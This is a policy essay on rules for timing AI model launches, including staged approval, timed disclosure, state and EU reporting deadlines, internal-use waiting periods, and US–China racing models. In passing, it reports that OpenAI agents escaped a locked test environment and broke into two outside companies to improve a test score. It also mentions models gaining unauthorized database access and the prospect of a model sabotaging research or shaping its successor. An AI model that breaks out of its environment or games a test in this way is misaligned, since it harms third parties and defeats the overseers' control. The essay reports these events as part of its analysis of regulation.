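AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) partly answers the objection that nobody can measure AI's risks well enough. It argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until companies had to produce evidence to sell them. On this view, regulators can require approval before good measurements exist, because the requirement leads companies to develop them. AI Now thinks the best time to demand evidence is before a product reaches the market, since the FDA's ability to act drops significantly afterward.

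That seems right about incentives. A developer that can launch only after measuring a risk will put more effort into measuring it. But the measurements may still be poor, and an early regulator might approve models based on tests that turn out to mean little. AI Now itself thinks drug-style review suits particular uses of AI, such as diagnosing disease, better than the general models underneath them. It says that testing a general model for every possible harm may be intractable, and that financial regulation may be a better guide there. So its argument supports organizing stages by use more than by number of users.

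### Should the first developer wait longer?

An approval process can unintentionally change the reward for going first. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern studied how long the FDA took to approve high-risk medical devices. The first device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than later ones. Stern estimated that a delay of this length added more than 7% to the cost of bringing a new device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first, perhaps because they could less easily afford the wait.

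A similar pattern in AI could cancel a lead. If A's first stage lasted six months and B's lasted four, both would reach open sale on July 1, and A would gain nothing from finishing in January.

One argument for treating the first model differently is that it may have abilities no regulator has tested before, while the second can go through existing tests. The second developer's users also benefit from whatever the first stage revealed.

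But Stern's results are a poor argument for deliberately penalizing pioneers. Reviews got shorter when the FDA published clear guidelines for a type of device, and the longer reviews had little to do with how new the technology was. This suggests that pioneers lost time because nobody had told them what to submit. That kind of delay discourages new products without making them safer, and a competent AI regulator would try to eliminate it.

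A deliberate penalty would also fall on A whether it had rushed or was simply better at its work. It would give each developer a reason to let another go first, and in Choi and colleagues' model companies can already wait too long in the hope of learning from a rival. It would also tempt developers to describe new abilities as minor extensions of old ones. Tying the length of a stage to the unresolved risks would be better. Pioneers would still often wait longer, but a careful pioneer could shorten the wait with better evidence.

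Approval can also favor early entrants. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter et al., 2010) found that the FDA tended to approve early drugs for a disease faster than later ones. Patients with no treatment have the most to gain from the first drug, and they pressure the agency to approve it. An AI regulator could face similar pressure to approve a model that finds software flaws or speeds up medical research.

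### Delay and the advantage of incumbents

The most common objection to approval is that it would slow useful technology. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who warned that review before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley".

Drug regulation gives this worry some support. After a 1962 law required companies to prove that new drugs worked, the number of new drugs introduced in the United States fell by more than half. Sam Peltzman blamed the law in a well-known 1973 study. But the decline had begun before 1962 and also occurred in other countries, so the law was probably only part of the cause.

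Delay would be a bigger disadvantage in AI in one respect, because models go out of date so quickly. A four-month stage could use up most of the period in which a model is among the best available. It would also be longer than some estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, so by the time it ended, customers waiting for A's model might be able to download one nearly as good that isn't subject to any stages.

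Delay can also limit what developers learn. Sam Altman, whom Guerreiro and colleagues quote, has argued that the only way to deal with AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". Staged approval partly answers this objection, because the developer still learns from the people who use the product. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer learns nothing new from users beyond a certain number. If 50,000 of a million customers are enough to reveal a problem, giving the product to the rest only exposes more people to it. The argument for a full launch is stronger for rare problems that show up only among millions of users.

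Other critics worry more about the government's power than about the delay. The James Madison Institute argues that officials could block models to extract political concessions, and it prefers voluntary testing. It cites a suggestion by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers give CAISI access to models with important new abilities a few weeks before release. Sexton agrees that politics is a danger but sees this as a reason against a voluntary regime. Officials forced Fable 5 off the market while the regime was voluntary, and a law with clear criteria might have restrained them. A voluntary scheme also can't do much to slow a race, since the developer under the most pressure can leave it.

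Approval might also protect large companies from new ones. AI Now, which favors strong regulation, accepts that the FDA's requirements have hindered competition between drug companies. The Institute for Security and Technology compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it becomes a frontier developer. The harm depends on where the threshold is set and who pays.

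High thresholds like the ones in Anthropic's framework spare small companies, but they would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model. A public testing service would help more, because it would remove much of the cost without lowering the standard.

Stages add the problem of deciding what the 5% is a percentage of. If it means 5% of a company's existing users, a company with 100 million users could give its new model to 5 million people in the first stage, while a newcomer with 1 million users could reach only 50,000. The larger company would get feedback and revenue from a hundred times as many users. Capping every company at the same number of users would avoid this and would favor newcomers if it favored anyone.

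## Timed disclosure

Timed disclosure requires much less of a regulator than staged approval does, because the regulator doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe enough to go further. The developer still chooses its own launch date.

The effect of disclosure on a race depends on who receives the information and what it covers. Rivals learn nothing from a confidential report to a regulator unless it leaks, but they can read a public report. Safety tests show how dangerous a model is, capability tests show how far its developer has got, and a description of methods helps others copy the model. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network measures both danger and capability, so publishing the result as safety information also reveals the developer's progress.

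The third question is when to disclose. Before training, a developer can disclose only its plans, such as those it would register under the yearly calendar. Before launch, it can disclose test results while there is still time for someone to object. At launch, customers can use the information, but rivals can learn much of it by trying the model. After launch, the main new information is about accidents and misuse.

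Developers gain less from rushing if they have to publish their methods before launch. Suppose rivals need four months to copy a new technique, about the time between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. A developer that reveals the technique at launch has it to itself for four months. If it had to reveal the technique two months before launch, it would have it to itself for only two months after launch, though it would also have less to gain from inventing the technique.

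Publishing capabilities can also speed up a race. A developer that believed it was six months ahead may cut its testing short if it learns that its rival is only three weeks behind.

### Learning that a rival is close

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability, between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

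Suppose there are two teams, the maximum capability is 2, and each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If a team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the chance of disaster for two pairs of teams.

| Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
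|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.5 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 55% | 20% |

In the first row, openness is very dangerous because the leader learns that it can take almost no safety precautions without losing its lead. In the second row, a weak leader learns that its rival is even weaker, so it takes more care. Over all possible pairs, the average chance of disaster is 33% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they also know their rival's. It would be zero if they knew neither, but AI developers can't avoid learning about their own models.

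The effect of openness depends on how bad losing is for a team. With a maximum capability of 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with or without openness if a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If a rival's success is worth half as much to a team as its own, the chance falls from 56% without openness to 42% with it. This case seems closer to an ordinary product launch, where the second developer still gets customers.

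### When luck affects who wins

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) adapted this model to states racing to build a dangerous military technology. In their version, the state with the higher score is more likely to win but can still lose. They use the term decisiveness for how much a small lead in score improves a state's chances.

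Openness makes the race safer when decisiveness is low, because two states that discover they are evenly matched gain little by cutting safety, and a state that discovers it is far behind has less reason to gamble. When decisiveness is high, evenly matched states give up nearly all their safety to get ahead. In the main example, openness becomes the more dangerous option at a decisiveness of about 6, where a state that is even with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 65% by giving up a tenth of the maximum safety level.

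Openness may make little difference to the chance of disaster, even in a very decisive race. If luck played no part in this example, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas would put that chance at about 49% with or without openness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate disclosure might have prevented some of this buildup. In contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 sped up the US satellite program by revealing that the Soviet space program was further along than the US government had thought. The United States, whose own program had been delayed, launched a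 satellite four months later. Both cases fit the theory, but they can't test it because they were chosen to illustrate it.

It isn't obvious which case AI resembles. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with rapid and predictable progress, which describes AI now. But the top AI system keeps changing, so no single launch seems to decide much. Both models also cover a single race, whereas developers compete repeatedly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back more easily when they can watch each other, because each can respond if the other speeds up.

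News about capabilities is riskiest when developers are closely matched, as the leading closed developers probably are. But these developers hire each other's staff and study each other's products, so they may not learn much from a public report.

Both models assume that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, but in AI the second developer launches too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's technology add to the danger, both states took less care because each got less of the benefit of its own caution.

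### Publishing failed tests

Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, studied a different kind of news, the discovery that a project doesn't work. Several firms consider investing in the same project, which is either good for all of them or bad for all. If it is good, only the first firm to invest earns anything. Each firm runs its own tests, which can show that the project is bad but never that it is good.

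If firms keep their failures private, a firm that sees nobody investing has to wonder whether its rivals have found a fault, so it waits for more evidence of its own. If firms publish their failures, a lack of bad news reassures them, and they invest sooner.

In one example from the paper, half of all projects are good, and investing costs 0.7 for a possible return of 1. Two firms that publish all their failures invest at time 0.53. If they publish none, neither invests before 1.06. The chance that a firm invests in a bad project is 43% either way. Publishing failures lets the firms learn twice as fast, but competition leads them to use the whole gain to invest earlier.

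This cancellation depends on the winner taking everything and on the firms being alike. When the firm that finishes second also earns something and one firm discloses more than the other, a rule that makes both disclose more can help. If the firm that finishes second earns very little, the same rule can make matters worse. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the reward for being first, and only then promoting disclosure. In AI, this would favor combining disclosure with a common deadline or another measure that narrows the gap between first and second place.

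They also find that a firm gains an advantage by sharing fewer failures than its rivals, because it learns more from them than they learn from it. So developers have a reason not to volunteer bad results, and a disclosure rule that covered only some developers would put them at a disadvantage.

The paper measures welfare by the firms' profits and, as Choi and colleagues point out, leaves out harm to society. In the basic model, a government that cares more than the firms do about avoiding bad launches is better off when failures stay private, but only because bad launches then happen later, though no less often.

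Evidence from medicine is more favorable to disclosure. Drug companies must report their trial results to regulators, and rivals can follow their progress fairly closely. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Krieger, which found that companies were more likely to drop a project after a rival abandoned one based on similar technology, even though they had less competition. AI developers also use similar technology, so disclosing one developer's failed test could keep another from repeating the mistake.

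### The deadlines in three sets of rules

California's SB 53 (2025) applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" launching a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

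New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced much of the original text with wording from California's law. It dropped the duty to hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk, but it gives developers less time to report incidents than California does.

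The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a safety report before they put one of the most advanced models on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But if the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can launch with a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late.

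| Rules | What is due | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Transparency report | Public | By launch |
| SB 53 | Changes to the developer's safety framework | Public | Within 30 days |
| SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use | State emergency office | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | State emergency office | Within 15 days |
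| RAISE Act | Transparency report | Public | By launch |
| RAISE Act | Summary of risks from internal use | State financial regulator | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | State financial regulator | Within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model meets the training threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting it or knowing that it will |
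| EU Code | Safety and Security Model Report | AI Office | By launch, with the extension described above |
| EU Code | Serious incident | AI Office | Within 2 days for major damage to critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

Both state laws also give a developer only 24 hours to tell the appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

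None of these deadlines requires a developer to wait between disclosure and launch. The EU notice can arrive long before launch, but the developer doesn't have to delay anything after sending it. New York also requires large developers to file a statement before they operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details and lasts up to two years, so it shouldn't hold up individual launches.

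### What the current deadlines change

A deadline tied to launch moves with it. If Company A brings its launch forward from March 1 to February 1, its transparency report is also due a month earlier. Company A can write most of the report while it is still testing, so the rule barely affects what it gains by launching early. The quarterly summaries follow their own schedule and stay confidential, so they give rivals no reason to slow down or speed up.

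The reports may change what a developer gains by skipping a test. If Company A leaves out a biology trial that Company B has done, customers can see that by comparing their reports. But neither state law sets a minimum amount of testing, and both let developers summarize their results and redact trade secrets. Customers would also have to care about a danger that will probably never affect them personally.

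State penalties are small. California can fine a large developer at most $1 million per violation, less than a day's revenue for a company earning $500 million a year. New York can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. But the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

California's law could delay a launch through the safety framework that each large developer has to publish and follow. If Company A commits to six weeks of testing in its framework, it breaks the law by skipping them. However, A can change its framework and has 30 days to publish the change. As the law is worded, A could apparently drop the commitment on March 1, launch on March 2 and publish the new framework on March 31. Its launch-day report could not mislead the public about whether it was following the framework, but that would not prevent the launch. Requiring companies to publish changes before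 they take effect would close this gap.

The EU Code comes closer to delaying launches, because signatories must judge that a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. That delay comes from a safety standard rather than the deadline for the report. California's SB 1047, a stricter bill, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

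SB 53 handles outside testing well. A developer can bring in testers early without first publishing a report, because giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deployment. The developer still can't avoid the report by starting with a small launch, since giving the model to even a few customers for ordinary use counts as deployment.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, examines how California should put the law into practice. It describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks what they claim. On this view, it would be unfair to call the law a failure for not slowing the race.

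More than a year after SB 53 passed, California still had to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports, so it is too early to know whether the law has made anyone test for longer. Singer and colleagues also want the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They note that AI models have already gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Under SB 53, a developer would have to report such a break-in only if someone was hurt, it caused catastrophic damage, or the model had also deceived its developer in a way that clearly increased the risk of catastrophe.

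### Publishing safety results a month before launch

A stronger rule would require developers to publish their safety results a fixed time before launch, such as 30 days. New York might not need a new law to try something like this, since MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the state's regulator may consider further publication requirements. But requiring developers to wait before launch might exceed the regulator's powers.

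The main benefit is that people could object while the developer still had time to respond. Suppose Company A publishes its report on March 1 and plans to launch on March 31, but has skipped a three-week laboratory study. If outside experts notice that day, A can run the study and publish the results by March 22 without delaying its launch. If A published the report on launch day instead, the experts would find out when customers already had the model. A could still ignore the experts, so the rule would work better if a regulator could order the missing study.

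The rule would still reward speed because, as with any waiting period of equal length, the first developer to publish would be the first to launch. Publishing first might even be an advantage in itself, since customers who hear on March 1 that a better model is coming may put off buying a rival's. Confidential filing doesn't create this second advantage, because customers don't learn of the model when it is filed.

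Because everyone has to wait 30 days after publishing, a rival that sees A's warning can launch first only if it has already published its own results, however many tests it skips. Suppose Company B published on February 20 but meant to keep improving its safeguards until mid-April. When it sees A's results, it can drop that work and launch on March 22. A regulator could prevent this by making each developer name a launch date when it publishes, and letting it move the date later but not earlier. Developers that the rule did not cover could still launch whenever they liked.

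Developers might also publish half-finished reports to start the 30 days, then do the real testing during the wait. The FDA discourages this among generic drug companies by requiring a substantially complete application, and an AI regulator could do the same. It would also need a rule for corrections, because if reporting a fault found on day 20 restarted the whole 30 days, A would have a strong reason to keep quiet. A short extension, just long enough for others to check the repair, would give A less reason to hide the fault.

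The risk of exposing trade secrets is a serious objection for individual companies, but a weaker one when the aim is to slow a race. If a report helped rivals start copying a technique a month sooner, a four-month head start would shrink to three, and rushing would be worth less. Developers would still lose some of their reward for research, and would probably respond by describing their results vaguely. The rule should therefore cover test results but not training methods.

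A stronger objection is that disclosure could help attackers. Outsiders cannot attack the model's safeguards before launch, but a detailed account of the safeguards' weak points would let criminals prepare. Results from biology tests could also show which dangerous tasks a model is good at. Developers could send those details to a regulator and publish only the type of test, who ran it and whether the model passed. The public version would then be less useful to outside experts, who could not judge whether the test was any good.

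A regulator could deal with the race to publish by keeping all reports sealed and releasing them together, for instance once a quarter, with launches allowed 30 days later. No developer could then win customers by publishing first, or see a rival's results in time to cut its own tests for that round. But as with any shared deadline, a developer that found a fault just before the date would be tempted to hide it.

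## Competition that launch rules do not reach

Most launch-timing rules apply when a model reaches customers. A developer waiting to launch can still use its newest model in its own research, and developers outside the rule don't have to wait. Premise 5 is that neither this internal use nor the developers outside the rule will undo what the rule achieves.

### How a held-back model can widen a lead

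If a developer uses a model to speed up its research while waiting to launch it, the developer will finish its next model sooner. A rival that finishes its own model later gets the same help later, so the first developer's lead may have grown by the time both are allowed to launch.

Suppose Company A finishes a model on January 1, Company B finishes an equally good one on March 1, and a rule keeps both off the market until July 1. Each new model makes its owner's research 50% faster. On January 1, A's lead, measured in months of work at the old speed, is two months. By July 1, A has done nine months of work on its next model. B has done six in the four months since March, so A's lead has grown to three months.

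B is still only two months behind in calendar time, because it now works faster too. But customers compare what models can do, and the gap in capabilities has grown by half.

The rule doesn't cause all of this, since A would have used its model internally even if it had launched in January. But by delaying the launch, the rule keeps rivals from seeing the model and copying it. Suppose that studying A's product would have let B finish a month earlier, on February 1. B would then have done 7.5 months' worth of work by July 1, and A would lead by only 1.5 months' worth.

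| Case | A's work by July 1 | B's work by July 1 | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launches at once and B learns from it | 9 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Both launch on July 1, with free internal use | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| The same, but each model must be three months old before researchers use it | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| The same, but researchers can't use either model before July 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The waiting period in the third row slows both companies without reducing A's lead, because A still gets its faster tool two months before B. Equal waiting periods for research have the same weakness as equal waiting periods for launch. A shared start date, as in the last row, works better because A gains nothing in research from finishing first.

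The example leaves out some effects of holding a model back. A loses user feedback and income that could have paid for research. But it can run experiments on the computing power that would have served the new model's customers.

### AI's part in AI research in 2026

The 50% in the example is an assumption, but AI does seem to be speeding up research. The best evidence is METR's finding that AI's help explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, and gave AI's help as the main reason.

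OpenAI's account is more cautious. According to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company's agents can do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, but AI systems do not yet produce successive generations of AI on their own, a process called full recursive self-improvement.

AI writes most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical account of a later Amodei essay, puts the share at Anthropic above 80%. AI's effect on research is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because people still choose many of the experiments and have to wait for training runs to finish.

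Developers already use models they have not launched. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that the company called a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, which are the kinds of internal use at issue here. Anthropic said it was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release, so no rule had kept it off the market.

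In late November, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the report drew on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models altogether. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

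A July incident supports that reply. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. The model was internal, so a rule about launch dates would not have applied. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* had already warned that a dangerous model can be stolen or accidentally released before any deployment rule takes effect.

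### The common deadline's weakness

Internal use weakens the common deadline more than the other launch rules, because a common deadline can hold finished models back the longest. Under the proposed yearly calendar, a model that Company A finishes on January 31 and one that Company B finishes on June 30 both can't launch until December 31. If using the new models again speeds up research by 50%, A does 16.5 months' worth of work on its next model in the 11 months before launch, and B does 9 months' worth in six. A's lead grows from 5 months of work to 7.5.

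The deadline therefore removes the reward for filing early, but finishing early is still an advantage. Although A gets no extra months of sales this year, it can file a better model next June. The plan's cap on training size would limit how A could use its research, but would not reduce the value of better algorithms.

A 30-day waiting period leaves much less time for this. Staged approval can hold a model back for months, but rivals have some chance to see what the model can do once its first users have access. Timed disclosure is least affected because it doesn't hold models back, and it can also cover internal use, as California's and New York's quarterly summaries already do.

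### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on future ones, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Safety work is exempt. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, which makes the internal rule more important. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time.

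*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making such a speed limit part of US law. The wait might be 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Companies would also have to assess an advanced model's risks before training it or using it internally.

In August, the AI Futures Project proposed a much longer wait, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If METR's time horizons kept growing at their November pace, they would increase by about 9% in 14 days, by 46% to 77% in 60 to 90 days, and more than fivefold in nine months. A two-week wait gives staff some time to study a new model but would hardly slow research, whereas a nine-month wait would leave researchers with tools far weaker than the newest ones.

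A nine-month wait would usually let the public use a model before the company's own researchers could. Society would then have some time to adapt to the model before it helped build a stronger one. The wait would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up research much have less reason to object, because they would expect companies to lose little by waiting.

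Auditors would check compliance by looking at what a model had been doing and deciding whether it had helped with AI research. Fixing a bug in training software clearly counts, unlike fixing one in billing software. Work on data tools is harder to classify, because a developer might use the same tools for both research and customer service. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these distinctions. It would like exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies abused them.

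Companies could also abuse the date on which training ends, because developers keep adjusting models after the main run. If these adjustments did not restart the nine months, a developer could finish a rough model early and improve it greatly during the wait. But if every adjustment restarted the nine months, no model would ever be old enough to use. A regulator would have to separate small changes from large ones, as it would under a minimum interval between launches.

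Auditors need good access to check any of this. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

### Fixed shares of computing power

Another AI Futures Project proposal would limit how companies divide their computing power. Companies might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

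Auditors inside the company would check that the customer share really served customers. A developer could get around this by having an outside firm run its model to generate training data and then taking the data back. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. If penalties were harsh enough, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might work in place of auditors.

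The safety share is harder to check because much research improves both safety and capability. The proposal would therefore require companies to publish their code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would pay for the research and give the results to its competitors. But a company might keep its best methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5% and raise it to 25% only once the arrangement worked.

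Reserving a share of computing power for customers could make an early launch more valuable. Suppose the shares are based on the computing power a company actually uses, and a company uses 70 units for customers, 25 for safety and 5 for capability research. If its products become outdated and customers need only 56 units, it has to cut capability research to 4. A developer that won customers early could therefore do more research than its rivals. To prevent this, a regulator would need to keep a launch-timing rule alongside the shares or set the research limit separately.

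The AI Futures Project calls all its proposals tentative and says it spent less than a week on them. It had studied the nine-month rule less closely than the others. It also expects both rules to slow AI at the wrong time. A fixed share of computing power would gain most of its extra time while models were still fairly weak, but slowing down matters most when AI is close to surpassing human experts. Its preferred system would have outside assessors estimate each company's risk and require the company to stay below a limit. But those estimates depend on judgment, so a government could more easily misuse them to punish a company it disliked.

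### Foreign companies and access to a large market

The common-deadline plan relies on access to the US market to make foreign companies comply. A rule that covered only US launches would be weak, because any developer, foreign or American, could launch elsewhere as soon as it finished. A developer with 40% of its sales in the United States would still get the full reward for speed on the other 60%. The rule would work better if companies that wanted to sell in the United States had to delay their launches in every country.

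Whether foreign companies would delay a model's release worldwide to keep selling in the US depends on the length of the wait. Suppose a finished model can sell at a steady rate for 12 months before a successor replaces it, and 40% of sales are American. A developer that refuses to wait keeps 60% of sales for 12 months, which is worth 7.2 months of worldwide sales. One that accepts a three-month wait gets nine months of worldwide sales, so it complies. With a six-month wait it gets only six, so it would do better to leave the US market.

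In this example, the longest wait a country can impose is 4.8 months, which is its share of the developer's sales multiplied by the model's selling life. If models sell for only six months, the limit is 2.4 months. For a developer with 5% of its sales in the United States, it is less than three weeks. Most companies with substantial American sales would accept a 30-day waiting period, but not a calendar that can delay a model by 11 months.

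Launches abroad also weaken the common deadline more than the other launch rules. The deadline works by making all rivals tie, and a single company outside its reach can break the tie. If a foreign company starts selling its model in February, the companies that launch together on December 31 will be ten months behind it.

### Open-weight models

Staged approval works least well for open-weight models. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't limit it to 5% of the market or withdraw it if the first stage goes badly. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that developers have very little control over how people use open-weight models, but can repair a closed model's safeguards as users find ways around them. A regulator could let American companies publish a model's weights only after the last stage, but it could do little about weights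 published abroad.

Holding back a closed model does little to keep its abilities from criminals once open-weight models have caught up. But open-weight developers might take longer to catch up if they had no new closed models to copy.

Developers disagree about whether to restrict open models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both warned policymakers about powerful ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), which notes that closed developers stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open competitors. But OpenAI also signed a letter supporting open weights. Anthropic did not sign it (Willison, 2026), but says it has never called for a ban and instead wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Lehane argues that frontier rules should depend on what a model can do, and that most open models compete on cost and control anyway.

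### Whether delay hands China the lead

The main objection to slowing American developers is that Chinese ones would overtake them. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by distilling American models and using algorithms Americans discovered. These figures imply that, without American work to copy, Chinese developers would advance at one-third to two-thirds of their present speed.

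A slower leader therefore leaves its followers less to copy, but the estimate implies that the United States could not pause for much more than a year. The AI Futures Project proposes that the country speed up again if China is about to take the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants limits on chip exports to China and better protection against theft and distillation, so that a slowdown would not give away the lead.

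The objection is weaker against launch-timing rules than against a pause, because launch-timing rules don't stop development. Foreign rivals might win customers during the delay, but they would not necessarily become more capable unless they stole the unlaunched model. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from secure against other governments' hackers. If that is right, an unlaunched model gives less of an advantage than it seems to.

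A launch-timing rule need not weaken the US lead, because companies can still use unreleased models internally, but this also lets them keep racing each other. Extending a nine-month rule to internal use would slow research itself, and the objection that the rule weakens the US lead over China would then apply in full.

### RAND's model of two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American research organization RAND, analyzes the choice each of two governments faces between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by spending less on reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

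A country whose rival holds back gains from accelerating if:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100 and B is 40. The table shows what one country can expect in each situation.

| Slower country's chance of being first | Cost of danger | Both hold back | Only this country accelerates | Only the rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 70 | 78 | 42 | 60 |
| 20% | 25 | 70 | 63 | 27 | 45 |
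| 40% | 10 | 70 | 66 | 54 | 60 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, so both end up with 60 when they could have had 70. In the second row, the danger is great enough that neither wants to accelerate alone.

The third row is one way to represent the argument about copying. If a leader that slows down also slows its followers, it has a better chance of staying ahead, and the temptation to accelerate disappears even though the danger is no greater than in the first row. This is only an illustration, because the two countries in the model are identical and neither starts with a lead.

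In every row, a country should accelerate if its rival does, however great the danger, because the rival's choice has already created that danger. Restraint therefore depends on each country being able to see that the other is holding back.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries compete over many rounds. In the simplest case, each country chooses one pace and keeps to it. With the first row's numbers and a 10% chance that AGI arrives in any round, mutual restraint is stable if it earns each country about 0.9 more per round before AGI arrives than accelerating alone would. With a 50% chance, the difference has to be 8, so agreement gets harder as AGI gets closer. If countries can respond to each other's earlier choices, fear of a permanent race can also sustain restraint, but only if they can detect cheating.

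The model leaves out the possibility that coming second is better than coming first, which is more plausible when the leader's work can be copied. It also assumes that governments control the pace of their companies' work. A launch-timing rule in one country would barely affect this race, because the race is over development rather than sales.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter making a similar argument. It said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,224 signatures within about a day, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. By a rough count that took employee numbers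 from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request to prepare in case a slowdown becomes necessary, not to slow down yet. That wording probably won signatures from people who disagree about the danger, so the letter is weak evidence of support for any particular rule. It is better evidence that the signers worry about AI research running faster than people can control. They mentioned efforts to monitor model releases only as something to build on.

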